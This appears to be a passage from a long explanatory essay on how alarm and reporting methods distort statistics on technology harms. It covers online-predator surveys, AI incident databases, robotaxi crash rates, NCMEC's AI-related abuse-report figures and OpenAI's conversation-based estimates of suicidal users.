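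Opponents argued that the bill targeted the wrong places. Bart Stupak said that 38 witnesses had testified at six hearings without one of them mentioning child exploitation at schools or libraries. The survey behind the famous number supported him. It found that 70% of the solicitations had reached children at home, 22% at someone else's home, 4% at school and 3% in a library. Several critics voted for the bill anyway. John Dingell called it a "political placebo" and said he would hold his nose. The House passed the bill, but it never became law.

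Meanwhile, the share of young people reporting unwanted online sexual solicitations was falling. *Online Victimization of Youth* (Wolak, Mitchell and Finkelhor, 2006) reported on a second survey, carried out in 2005, and a third followed in 2010. The three surveys used the same definition and found shares of 19%, 13% and 9%, according to *Understanding the decline in unwanted online sexual solicitations for U.S. youth 2000-2010* (Mitchell, Jones and colleagues, 2013). Children aged 10 to 12 accounted for most of the fall. Harassment rose from 6% to 9% to 11%, as Collier (2011) noted in *Declines in 2 online risks for youth*. Collier, who writes about young people and technology, complained that the fear of predators had drawn attention away from this more common problem.

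### Why it keeps happening

The sociologist Stanley Cohen described a similar sequence in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the newspaper uproar over fights between Mods and Rockers, two groups of British teenagers, at seaside towns in 1964. In what he called a *moral panic*, a group or condition comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The news media exaggerate and stereotype it, editors, clergy and politicians condemn it, and experts offer remedies. Then the matter fades or leads to a new law. Cohen called the stereotyped villain a folk devil. In the American story this was the middle-aged stranger at a keyboard, although only 4% of the solicitations were known to come from adults over 25.

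Finkelhor, whose own survey had supplied the number, had a more specific explanation. In *The Internet, Youth Deviance and the Problem of Juvenoia* (2010), he coined the word *juvenoia* for an exaggerated fear about what social change does to the young. *'Juvenoia,' Part 1* (Collier, 2011) sets out his case that public fear went beyond the evidence, since most measures of trouble among young Americans had improved as the internet spread. Finkelhor thought that parents' fear for their children may be partly innate, and that modern parents of every political and religious kind feel they are raising children against the surrounding culture. This helps explain why a rude message to a 13-year-old alarms people more than the same message to an adult. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people are also alarmed when technology harms grown men with savings.

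The psychologist Amy Orben looked at the role of her own profession. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) takes its name from Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to roll a boulder uphill for ever, and starts with a paediatrician, Mary Preston, who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben divides the cycle into four stages:

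1. A new technology spreads, and people become worried about its effect on a vulnerable group, usually the young.
2. Politicians take up the worry and hand the search for an answer to scientists.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they treat the technology as new and have no theory carried over from the last one.
4. Answers come too slowly to guide policy. By then the public has moved on to another technology, and the cycle starts again.

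The history of the "one in five" figure fits Orben's account well. Congress responded to a worry by ordering a study, and by the time it legislated, teenagers had moved from chat rooms to MySpace. The EU Kids Online questions on generative AI also fit the third stage, because they left out the network's own question about upset. Orben argues that researchers who start over with each new technology can't find out quickly enough whether the worries are justified.

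### A blog post becomes a study

On 2 February 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms, published a blog post summarising 108 entries added over three months. One part of the post, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), was headed "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". TechCentral.ie followed on 9 February with *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026), and Fraud Intelligence's *Deepfake-enabled fraud is now "default business model", finds AI incident logger* (2026) called the post the database's "latest report". Abraham and colleagues, one of whom works for the organisation that runs the database, present the episode as a warning about how eagerly the public takes up such statements.

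Atherton had sorted news stories into themes, which is useful, but he had not measured how much fraud takes place. Judging by their titles, about a quarter of the 108 entries concern fakes made to take people's money. One covers 5,000 Swedish investors who lost a combined 500 million kronor, and another covers a play-school owner in India who lost about $1,080, but each counts as one incident. Some of the cases dated from 2023 and had only just entered the database. Atherton used "industrial" to describe the method, meaning that scammers run the same trick through the same advertising systems again and again, but the headline used it to describe the amount of fraud.

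In the older case, people who retold the figure changed its content by describing rude messages as contact from predators. Journalists left Atherton's claim much as it was but presented an editor's impression as a study's finding. The claim may still be right. Abraham and colleagues analyzed the database's 296 deepfake incidents, adjusting for public attention and the popularity of the software that makes deepfakes. They found that reported incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of their data. Publicity alone therefore probably doesn't explain the growth, though they caution that their result describes patterns of reporting, not the harm itself.

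### How alarm changes the numbers

Alarm also affects the data that people later use to judge whether it was justified. The simplest way it does this is by raising the reporting probability, one of the three quantities behind any count of recorded cases. American police forces responded to the fear of predators by having officers pose as children online. *Trends in Arrests of "Online Predators"* (2009), a summary of research by Finkelhor's centre, reports 644 arrests for soliciting these officers in 2000 and 3,100 in 2006. Arrests for soliciting real children rose by 21%, from 508 to 615, slightly less than the share of young people online, which went from 73% to 93%. Total arrests more than tripled, but 96% of the increase came from the decoys. Perhaps the decoys caught men who would otherwise have found a child, which would have kept down the number of arrests involving real children. Either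 way, the total mostly reflects how many officers were looking.

Members of Congress used numbers of this kind in 2006. Upton cited a 2,026% rise in the FBI's caseload of online predators over ten years. Michael Fitzpatrick, who sponsored the bill, said that tips about child pornography had risen from 3,267 in 1998 to 106,119 in 2004. NCMEC's tipline had opened only in March 1998, and at the time of the first survey about 10% of parents could name any authority to report such things to. There must have been more material to report in 2004 than in 1998, but far more people also knew where to report it.

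Alarm can also change what people call their own experiences. Suppose that every year 10% of teenagers have a conversation with a chatbot that makes them uneasy. Before a scare, one in five of them would call the conversation harmful, and afterwards half would. A survey that asks about "harmful" conversations would show a rise from 2% to 5%, although the conversations were the same. Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed in 2023 that something like this may be happening with mental health. Awareness campaigns help some people recognise a real disorder, but may lead others to see a disorder in ordinary distress. Foulkes and Andrews called this the prevalence inflation hypothesis and asked researchers to test it.

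Some survey questions depend more than others on how a child interprets what happened. *Presidential Pledge Supporting Research* (2024), from the American campaign group Enough Is Enough, includes a survey in which 40% of minors said that someone online had tried "to befriend and manipulate" them. To answer, a child has to judge what the other person wanted. After a school lesson on grooming, a girl may decide that an earlier friendly message was an attempt to manipulate her, and she may be right. Her answer raises the percentage whether the lesson helped her recognise a real attempt or made her suspicious of a harmless boy. The steep rise to 2026 in European children who say that something online upset them is open to the same doubt. The Youth Internet Safety Surveys were less vulnerable to this problem because they asked about specific events, such as a request for sexual information, and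 left the labelling to the researchers. Their figure fell during the years when fear of predators was at its height.

With AI, an alarming report can itself be counted as an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. One entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Surges, Prompting Defensive Innovation* (2023), covers a report of a 31-fold rise in deepfake fraud by Onfido, a company that sells identity checks. The monitor classed the report as an incident. Another entry, OECD's *Deepfake AI Tools Fuel Surge in Cybercrime and Fraud* (2025), is also a news story about a report on the trend. When a database logs press coverage of such a report, its incident count rises by one even though nobody else has lost any money.

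### Telling a panic from a warning

Calling a worry a panic doesn't show that it is false, though people who use the word often mean that. Cohen wrote in the introduction to a later edition that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it never happened, only that the reaction is out of proportion. Showing that a reaction is out of proportion requires knowing the size of the problem, which is usually what is in dispute.

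The better argument for scepticism is that alarm follows nearly every new medium, so it is weak evidence of harm. If adults become alarmed about every harmful technology and nine in ten harmless ones, someone who thought a new technology had a 20% chance of being harmful should raise that to only about 22% on hearing of the alarm. But the alarm is no reason to go below 20% either. Around 1900, American campaigners said that cigarettes corrupted boys, and several states banned their sale. Much of the campaign was moralising of the kind Cohen later described, but cigarettes turned out to kill on an enormous scale.

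Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist whose *The Anxious Generation* (2024) blames smartphones and social media for rising depression among teenagers, rejects the comparison with radio and comics. Researchers who share his view argue that talk of panic gave governments and companies an excuse to wait while a generation grew up with the harm. They add that acting needlessly would do less damage than waiting if the harm is real, since an unnecessary limit on phones in schools does little damage and is easy to lift. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book for *Nature*, replied that the evidence does not support so strong a claim about cause, and that a wrong explanation could distract people from the real reasons teenagers are unhappy.

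A second argument for the alarm is that a warning that works will later look like a panic. Mitchell (2007) suggested that education and policing may have caused the fall in solicitations after 2000. If so, the fear did some good, and the fall isn't evidence that it was foolish. Collier instead attributed the fall to teenagers moving from anonymous chat rooms to sites where they mostly talked to people they knew. A reader who worked with victims protested in a comment on Collier's post that the "bean counters" were misleading people into thinking all was well while abusers used the internet more and more. Someone in that job meets only children who came to harm, while a survey of 1,500 includes hardly any, so the reader and the survey could both have been accurate about the children they covered.

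A danger can also be real while the public has the wrong picture of it. *Online Predators and Their Victims* (2008), from Finkelhor's centre, says the problem is serious but the usual publicity about it is largely inaccurate. The typical offender seduced a teenager rather than tricking or abducting a small child. He was open about being an adult, and the teenager often thought of it as a romance, so warnings about strangers who hide who they are would do little to protect that teenager.

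One way to separate these possibilities is to check whether severe cases rise along with mild ones. If people are only relabelling, mild cases should account for most of the growth, because few people needed a campaign to tell them that a rape or an emptied bank account was harmful. The test also works on falling numbers. Between 2000 and 2005 all solicitations dropped from 19% to 13%, but by Haselton's account the aggressive kind went from 3% to 4%, a change small enough to be chance. Most of the later improvement was also in requests to talk about sex or give sexual information. The fall that sceptics liked to quote was therefore in the milder encounters, and is little evidence about the worst ones.

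Timing can also help separate a true increase in harm from one caused by attention. A true increase should begin before the publicity or appear in places the publicity didn't reach, whereas an increase caused by attention should follow the headlines. Researchers can also look for records that alarm does not easily change, such as deaths, or ask about a specific event in the same words for years. NCMEC's reports of adults enticing children online rose from 44,155 in 2021 to 186,819 in 2023, according to Enough Is Enough. To find out how much of that increase is new crime, someone would have to check a random sample of each year's reports and count the children who had sent a picture, paid money or met the person.

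For deepfake fraud, it would help to look first at total losses to investment scams, whether or not AI was involved. Victims usually can't tell whether a scammer used AI, and the database's editors are unsure too, which is why so many of their titles begin with "Purported". Fake celebrity endorsements are also older than deepfakes. If criminals are only replacing old tricks with newer ones, deepfake cases will multiply while total losses stay on their earlier path. If AI lets criminals reach more people or fool a larger share of them, total losses in bank and police records should grow faster than before.

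## Incident databases compared with mandatory crash reports

Banks and police forces can add up the money that people lose to fraud, but nobody keeps a register of harm from AI in general. The closest substitutes are collections of news stories, of which the best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. For self-driving cars, researchers can check such a collection against a compulsory record, because California requires companies that test the cars to report every collision.

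### How an event becomes an entry

Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each one describes an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions in the database, and 123 named people had sent 84% of the submissions. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read, though some run searches or alerts. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on the reading habits of about a hundred people.

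The OECD's collection is mostly automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents (events that led to harm), hazards (events that plausibly could) and unrelated news. The software works through the news four days at a time, so articles about the same event published further apart can become separate entries, for example when a family sues months after a death.

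Duplicates like these can distort a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases to compare with their estimate of bad chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database has the opposite problem, because one entry can cover many victims. It had 21 entries for 2025 on deepfake investment scams against Americans. A language model's estimate of the number of victims in those entries ranged from 23 to 970,166.

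Both collections are skewed towards sudden, dramatic events that obviously involve AI, appear in English-language news and happen to people who can attract attention. Mengesha and colleagues give an example of what they miss: a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern. Both collections also miss private harms, for similar reasons. A teenager who gives up her friends to talk to a chatbot may be worse off, but there is no event for a journalist to report.

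Some entries record no harm at all. The OECD's March 2026 entry *Potential Developmental Risks of AI Exposure for Young Children* covers a warning from experts that AI-generated videos and AI tutors might affect how small children develop. According to its machine-written summary, "no concrete harm is reported". The monitor correctly labels the entry a hazard under its own definitions, and users can filter hazards out. But hazards make up 37% of the 14,530 entries that Mengesha and colleagues found, so anyone who quotes the combined total as a count of harms greatly overstates the number. The filter isn't fully reliable, as the monitor's entry on Onfido's report showed.

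### What the yearly totals can support

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report lists this 55% increase among its chapter highlights, directly after the finding that safety testing is not keeping up with AI, so a reader could easily take it as a sign that AI is becoming less safe. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* presents the increase more cautiously, as a reflection of how widely people now use these systems. It also reports that the OECD monitor reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026, with an average above 300 in recent months. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by type and severity, and notes that *Time* magazine and the *World Disasters Report* have used the results.

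More than 300 a month is over 3,600 a year, about ten times the AI Incident Database's total. The two collections cover the same world, so most of that gap must come from how they gather and divide up stories. Changes in method can also move a total from one year to the next. A new volunteer or a better classifier would raise it even if no more people were harmed. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that totals for past years also change, because editors keep adding old cases. The latest year's total is therefore usually incomplete, which makes recent growth look smaller than it will later.

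An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, avoids some of these problems by measuring what share of the coverage each of 14 themes receives. If the monitor starts to collect twice as many stories of every kind, the shares stay the same. But a theme's share can fall even as the harm grows, if coverage of another theme grows faster.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest treating the databases as a lower bound, because so much harm goes unreported that even a list with some duplicates probably understates it. Figures on investment fraud support this. The FBI's complaint centre received about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $632 million, compared with the 21 database entries for that year. The true number of cases is probably far higher still, since older surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to a government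 body or a consumer bureau. A lower bound that is hundreds of times too low can prove that a harm exists, but is little use for judging how common it is.

### News stories set against collision reports

Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report a collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, however little attention it gets. They must also report each year how many miles their cars drove themselves. Abraham and colleagues used these records to test whether the AI Incident Database tracks actual events.

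They compared the database's 75 incidents with self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025, month by month, with the state's collision reports from January 2019 onwards. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state's reports had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, so one explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. News can lag behind events, so they also shifted the series against each other by up to six months either way. The highest correlation, with the news two months behind the collision reports, was 0.199, still not statistically significant.

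The team then applied rules that sort each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", based on how high the count is compared with its usual level and whether it is rising. The rules gave both series the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.062. A program that detects sudden shifts found five in the collision reports and three in the news, and only two of them coincided.

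In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise suspended its service, and its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the number of self-driving car incidents in the database rose over the following months because the press was covering the story. Someone relying on the news would have concluded that the danger was growing, even though Cruise had taken its cars off the road.

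The test is somewhat unfair to the database, because the two series don't cover the same things. The 75 incidents include some from outside California and some with Teslas, which a human driver supervises. One is about the navigation app Waze and wildfires, which has little to do with self-driving. A list restricted to driverless cars in California might have matched better. The phases also could not agree in more than half of the months, because the database had no incidents in 54% of them, while California had at least one collision in every month. In the other months, the phases matched about a third of the time. Abraham and colleagues also give the overlap as 85 months, although January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74. Fixing these problems probably wouldn't turn a correlation of 0.12 into a good one, but the exact figures deserve less weight than the general result.

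To see whether the cars were becoming safer, the team divided the database's incidents by the miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. There were 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed flat, while the rate per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month, or 1.1 over the four years. That would be a large improvement, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time.

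Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but the numerator of their rate is incidents found in the news, not the state's count of collisions. A fall in that rate could mean that the cars crashed less per mile, or that reporters lost interest in robotaxis once they became ordinary.

The team argues that experts can extract more information from the database than a formula can. By reading the articles behind the entries, they picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in California in June 2022 and its exit after October 2023. They report that this identified two of the most important shifts in the official record. But they already knew the history and had seen the collision data, so a fair test would need experts who knew neither. They also assumed that no company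 makes its cars more dangerous, so that the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. That is probably true most of the time, but a monitoring system has to be able to detect the exceptions.

### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the team had no equivalent of miles for its second case. It used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and star projects much as they would bookmark them. The team added up the stars for eight popular deepfake programs, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months to account for old software falling out of use.

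GitHub stars are a poor measure of use. A student may star a program and never run it, while a scammer may use a paid website or phone app and never visit GitHub. One copy of a program can also make thousands of fakes. The team found that its main result, a lasting rise in reported incidents from about the start of 2022, holds when stars lose weight faster or other settings change. But every check used the same stars, so the checks can't show whether stars are the right thing to divide by.

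The choice matters most for recent months. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before, but the adjusted figure was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had also grown. One version of the analysis classifies these months as "rare and mitigated", even though the raw count was a record. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether each use of a deepfake tool now does less harm or the number of stars has grown faster than real use. Their three forecasts for the following year were 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month.

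Their findings on what reduced the risk are weaker still. They report that deepfake risk fell significantly after TikTok tightened its policy in August 2020, and conclude that early action by platforms works. The test compares the three months before the change with the three months after. The database was then recording about one deepfake incident every three months, so the reported fall may reflect only one or two news stories.

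Reported deepfake incidents rose from an average of 0.3 a month before March 2022 to 6.5 a month afterwards. We can't tell from the GitHub stars whether deepfakes became more harmful per use. Total losses to investment fraud are a better guide to the harm. They rose from $6.57 billion in 2024 to $8.65 billion in 2025 in the FBI figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected, while complaints rose from about 48,000 to about 73,000. One year's rise isn't enough to tell whether losses have departed from their earlier trend.

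### Crashes per mile

Self-driving cars are the only widely used form of AI for which outsiders can calculate a fairly good harm rate. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crash reports therefore nearly doubled, while the estimated rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

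The 2025 mileage is extrapolated from milestones that Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, announced on social media, and from a guess at Waymo's share of all automated driving. That guess is the average of two estimates, 49% and 68%. The rate fell under either estimate, to about 4.4 per million miles with the lower share and about 7.4 with the higher one.

The robotaxi rate of 5.4 should not be compared with the rate for human drivers, because robotaxi companies report scrapes that no driver would call the police about. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile an hour. American police records show about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so a direct comparison would make robotaxis look more dangerous than people.

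Waymo's own comparison leaves out these minor collisions. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, up to the end of June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
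| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark in four steps:

1. They took police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways and anything other than passenger vehicles.
2. They counted crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo's figures count its own cars, so the human figures have to count cars too.
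3. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. This matters a great deal, because the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix.
4. For the "any reported injury" row only, they raised the human rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police.

The adjustment in the last step raises the recorded rate by almost half, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Waymo acknowledges that this estimate comes from several sources, that its margin of error is hard to calculate, and that the true share may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%.

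The other two rows have no such adjustment, although human drivers probably fail to report some of those crashes too. This makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. Under-reporting would matter far more in a comparison of minor crashes, because NHTSA believes that police never hear of most crashes that only damage property. Waymo's page gives the unreported share of these crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another.

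A more serious issue is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and people in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo defends this because it wants to know how its cars change the danger on roads with their current mix of drivers and cars. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver in a new car would want a different benchmark, and the gap in crash rates would presumably be smaller. Waymo replies that there are no public data on crash rates and miles for taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

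Waymo profits from a good result, and its employees wrote most of the research, though the main papers appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Outsiders can check much of it, because the crashes come from compulsory reports and Waymo publishes a list of the ones it counted. Waymo supplies the mileage figures, but it would have to overstate them more than fivefold to erase the difference in injury crashes. Some safety advocates call the data incomplete (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). That criticism is fair for serious injuries, because Waymo marks a case "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time.

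The serious-injury figure also rests on very few events. Waymo had about 3 such crashes, while the benchmark predicts 58. Even if several "unknown" cases turned out to be serious, the difference would still be large. Deaths are too rare to compare, because at the average American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about 3 over this distance.

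The evidence is good enough to conclude that Waymo's cars injure people much less often per mile than the average driver on the same city streets. It doesn't cover snow, freeways or other companies' cars.

### A million reports from one company

Mandatory reports can mislead as badly as news stories if nobody knows what each report represents. American technology companies must tell NCMEC's CyberTipline about any child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but the law sets no common standard for how hard they must look. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

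More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Amazon had been scanning data collected from outside sources to train its AI models, and it reported files that matched digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It removed the material before training, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. By Amazon's account, none of the images it reported was AI-generated. Some were existing pictures of real children, but many were not abuse images at all, because Amazon had set its scan to flag even doubtful matches.

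In July 2025 the New York Times reported that the CyberTipline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. A day later the newspaper corrected the story to explain that the number included attempts to create such images. The correction still left out that most of the reports concerned old material found in training data, as Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

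In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traced the confusion to one box on the reporting form, labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for a fake image, a user's request for one, or a real image in a training set. NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed form, but that the usefulness of any form depends on what companies enter. Amazon's reports contained neither the files nor their fingerprints. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the information needed to act on them.

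NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) later broke the total down. The figures are all minimums, so they add up to slightly less than 1.5 million.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with nothing that police could act on | 1,100,000 |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without a written prompt | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to know what | 133,000 |
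| Users trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and a prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse images that companies found in training data, not counting Amazon's | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse images and that reports of them were few. An NCMEC official had also told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from everyone except Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". The breakdown published in March makes that conclusion look too reassuring. Without Amazon, at least 330,000 reports remain, about five times the entire 2024 total. Only 7,000 clearly concern finished AI-generated images, but NCMEC also counts users who altered files or tried to generate images, for a total of more than 182,000.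 Some of the growth may come from AI companies checking their users' uploads more thoroughly, but the totals can't show how much.

The box on the form also leads to undercounting. From 2023 to 2025, companies marked about 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000. Companies therefore left most of the AI-generated images and videos unmarked, while the same field included over a million reports unrelated to AI-generated images.

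Changes in the law can have a similar effect. In 2024 Congress required platforms to report child sex trafficking, and reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to the new law and believes the figures are now closer to the truth. The two totals do not show whether more children were trafficked in 2025 than in 2023.

NCMEC also publishes a much smaller number that is closer to a count of harm. In 2024 and 2025 it recorded more than 275 identified children who were direct victims of AI-generated abuse images, many of which were made by someone the child knew. The true number is certainly higher, because this count leaves out children nobody has identified. But it counts actual victims, while some of the 1.5 million reports may be false matches in files that no one at NCMEC ever saw.

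## What AI companies' own usage data show

AI companies hold their users' conversations, so they can search last week's messages for a problem and divide what they find by the number of users, without relying on news reports or on what teenagers remember. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several shares of this kind since 2025, which have a denominator that incident databases lack. But these shares describe what people typed and what the chatbot answered, which seldom reveals whether anybody came to harm.

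### How a company counts conversations

Companies use a language model to sort conversations because there are hundreds of millions of them, too many for people to read. Staff write a case definition, such as "the user shows explicit signs of planning suicide", and apply it by hand to a small batch. They then have a model apply the same definition, compare its labels with their own, and reword the definition where the two disagree. When Anthropic studied emotional conversations with its chatbot Claude in 2025, it repeated this process until staff and the model agreed more than 80% of the time. The model then labelled a sample of about 4.5 million conversations. Staff check some of the labels, and the company can multiply the share that meets the definition by its total number of users or conversations.

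For the hand check, Anthropic's raters read only conversations that users had agreed to share, for instance by sending feedback or reporting a bug. This protects other users' privacy, but people who send feedback may have had unusual conversations, so a classifier that does well on theirs could do worse on the rest.

### OpenAI's 0.15%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and these groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Platformer calculated the equivalent figure for psychosis and mania as 560,000 and called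 such numbers "disturbingly large in absolute terms".

The 1.2 million people brought their distress to ChatGPT, and the figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused any of it. A man who has been planning his death for a month and mentions it to ChatGPT is counted whether the reply persuades him to call a helpline or makes things worse. The share of users counted would rise if chatbots drove more people to despair, but also if more despairing people trusted a chatbot enough to tell it, which might be good news.

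To find out whether ChatGPT's users are more likely than other people to plan or intend suicide, one would need the weekly rate among people of the same ages in the same countries. OpenAI gave no such comparison, and national surveys usually ask about a whole year. In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, 5% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, 1.4% had made a plan and 0.6% had made an attempt. If each person's planning lasted one week, about 0.03% of adults would be planning suicide in any given week. If it lasted eight weeks, the share would be about 0.2%.

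OpenAI's 0.15% lies between these, so it is roughly what one might expect from any large group of people. The comparison is crude because ChatGPT's users live all over the world, some are teenagers, and many people with a plan would never mention it to a chatbot. Still, anyone who cites the 0.15% as a sign that ChatGPT is making people suicidal has to explain why it isn't higher than the background rate.

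A weekly share can't be turned into a yearly one either. If the same people appear every week, 0.15% of users are affected over a year, but if different people appear each week, nearly 8% are.

When shares are this low, small classifier errors can greatly distort them, just as a few false answers can distort a survey of a rare harm. OpenAI warns of this in a footnote and says its estimates may change materially. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental-health support. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A language model that screened the same 600 caught all six and correctly passed 99.2% of the others, but the five it wrongly flagged made up almost half of its flags.

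On a general chatbot, where such conversations are rarer, five out of six flags from a screener with the same accuracy would be wrong. OpenAI's classifier must be much more accurate, or the company must correct for the errors, because otherwise it would have reported a share near 1%. But if the classifier wrongly flags one user in 2,000, a third of the 1.2 million users were flagged by mistake. OpenAI published no error rates with the figure.

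Checking by hand is slow. To estimate a share of 0.15% to within about a fifth of its value, clinicians would need roughly 100 true cases, which would mean reading nearly 70,000 randomly sampled conversations.

### Newer figures, mostly about use

OpenAI has published more since then, but little of it updates the 0.15%. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations, but gives no new share. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives aggregated data on how often people use ChatGPT and for what, which could help with the denominator of a rate. Google had published no figure comparable to the 0.15% for Gemini, the second most used chatbot, by May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

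In October 2026 OpenAI released its first figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Both figures measure how much teenagers use ChatGPT rather than whether it harms them. The average is reassuring about the typical teenager but gives very little information about the few who might be in trouble, since up to 20,000 of every million teenagers could be having these very long sessions.

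*OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, adds that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as evidence that its measures work. But most chats are short, and some of those teenagers would have stopped within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could estimate how many by withholding the reminder from a random tenth of the teenagers who would otherwise see it.

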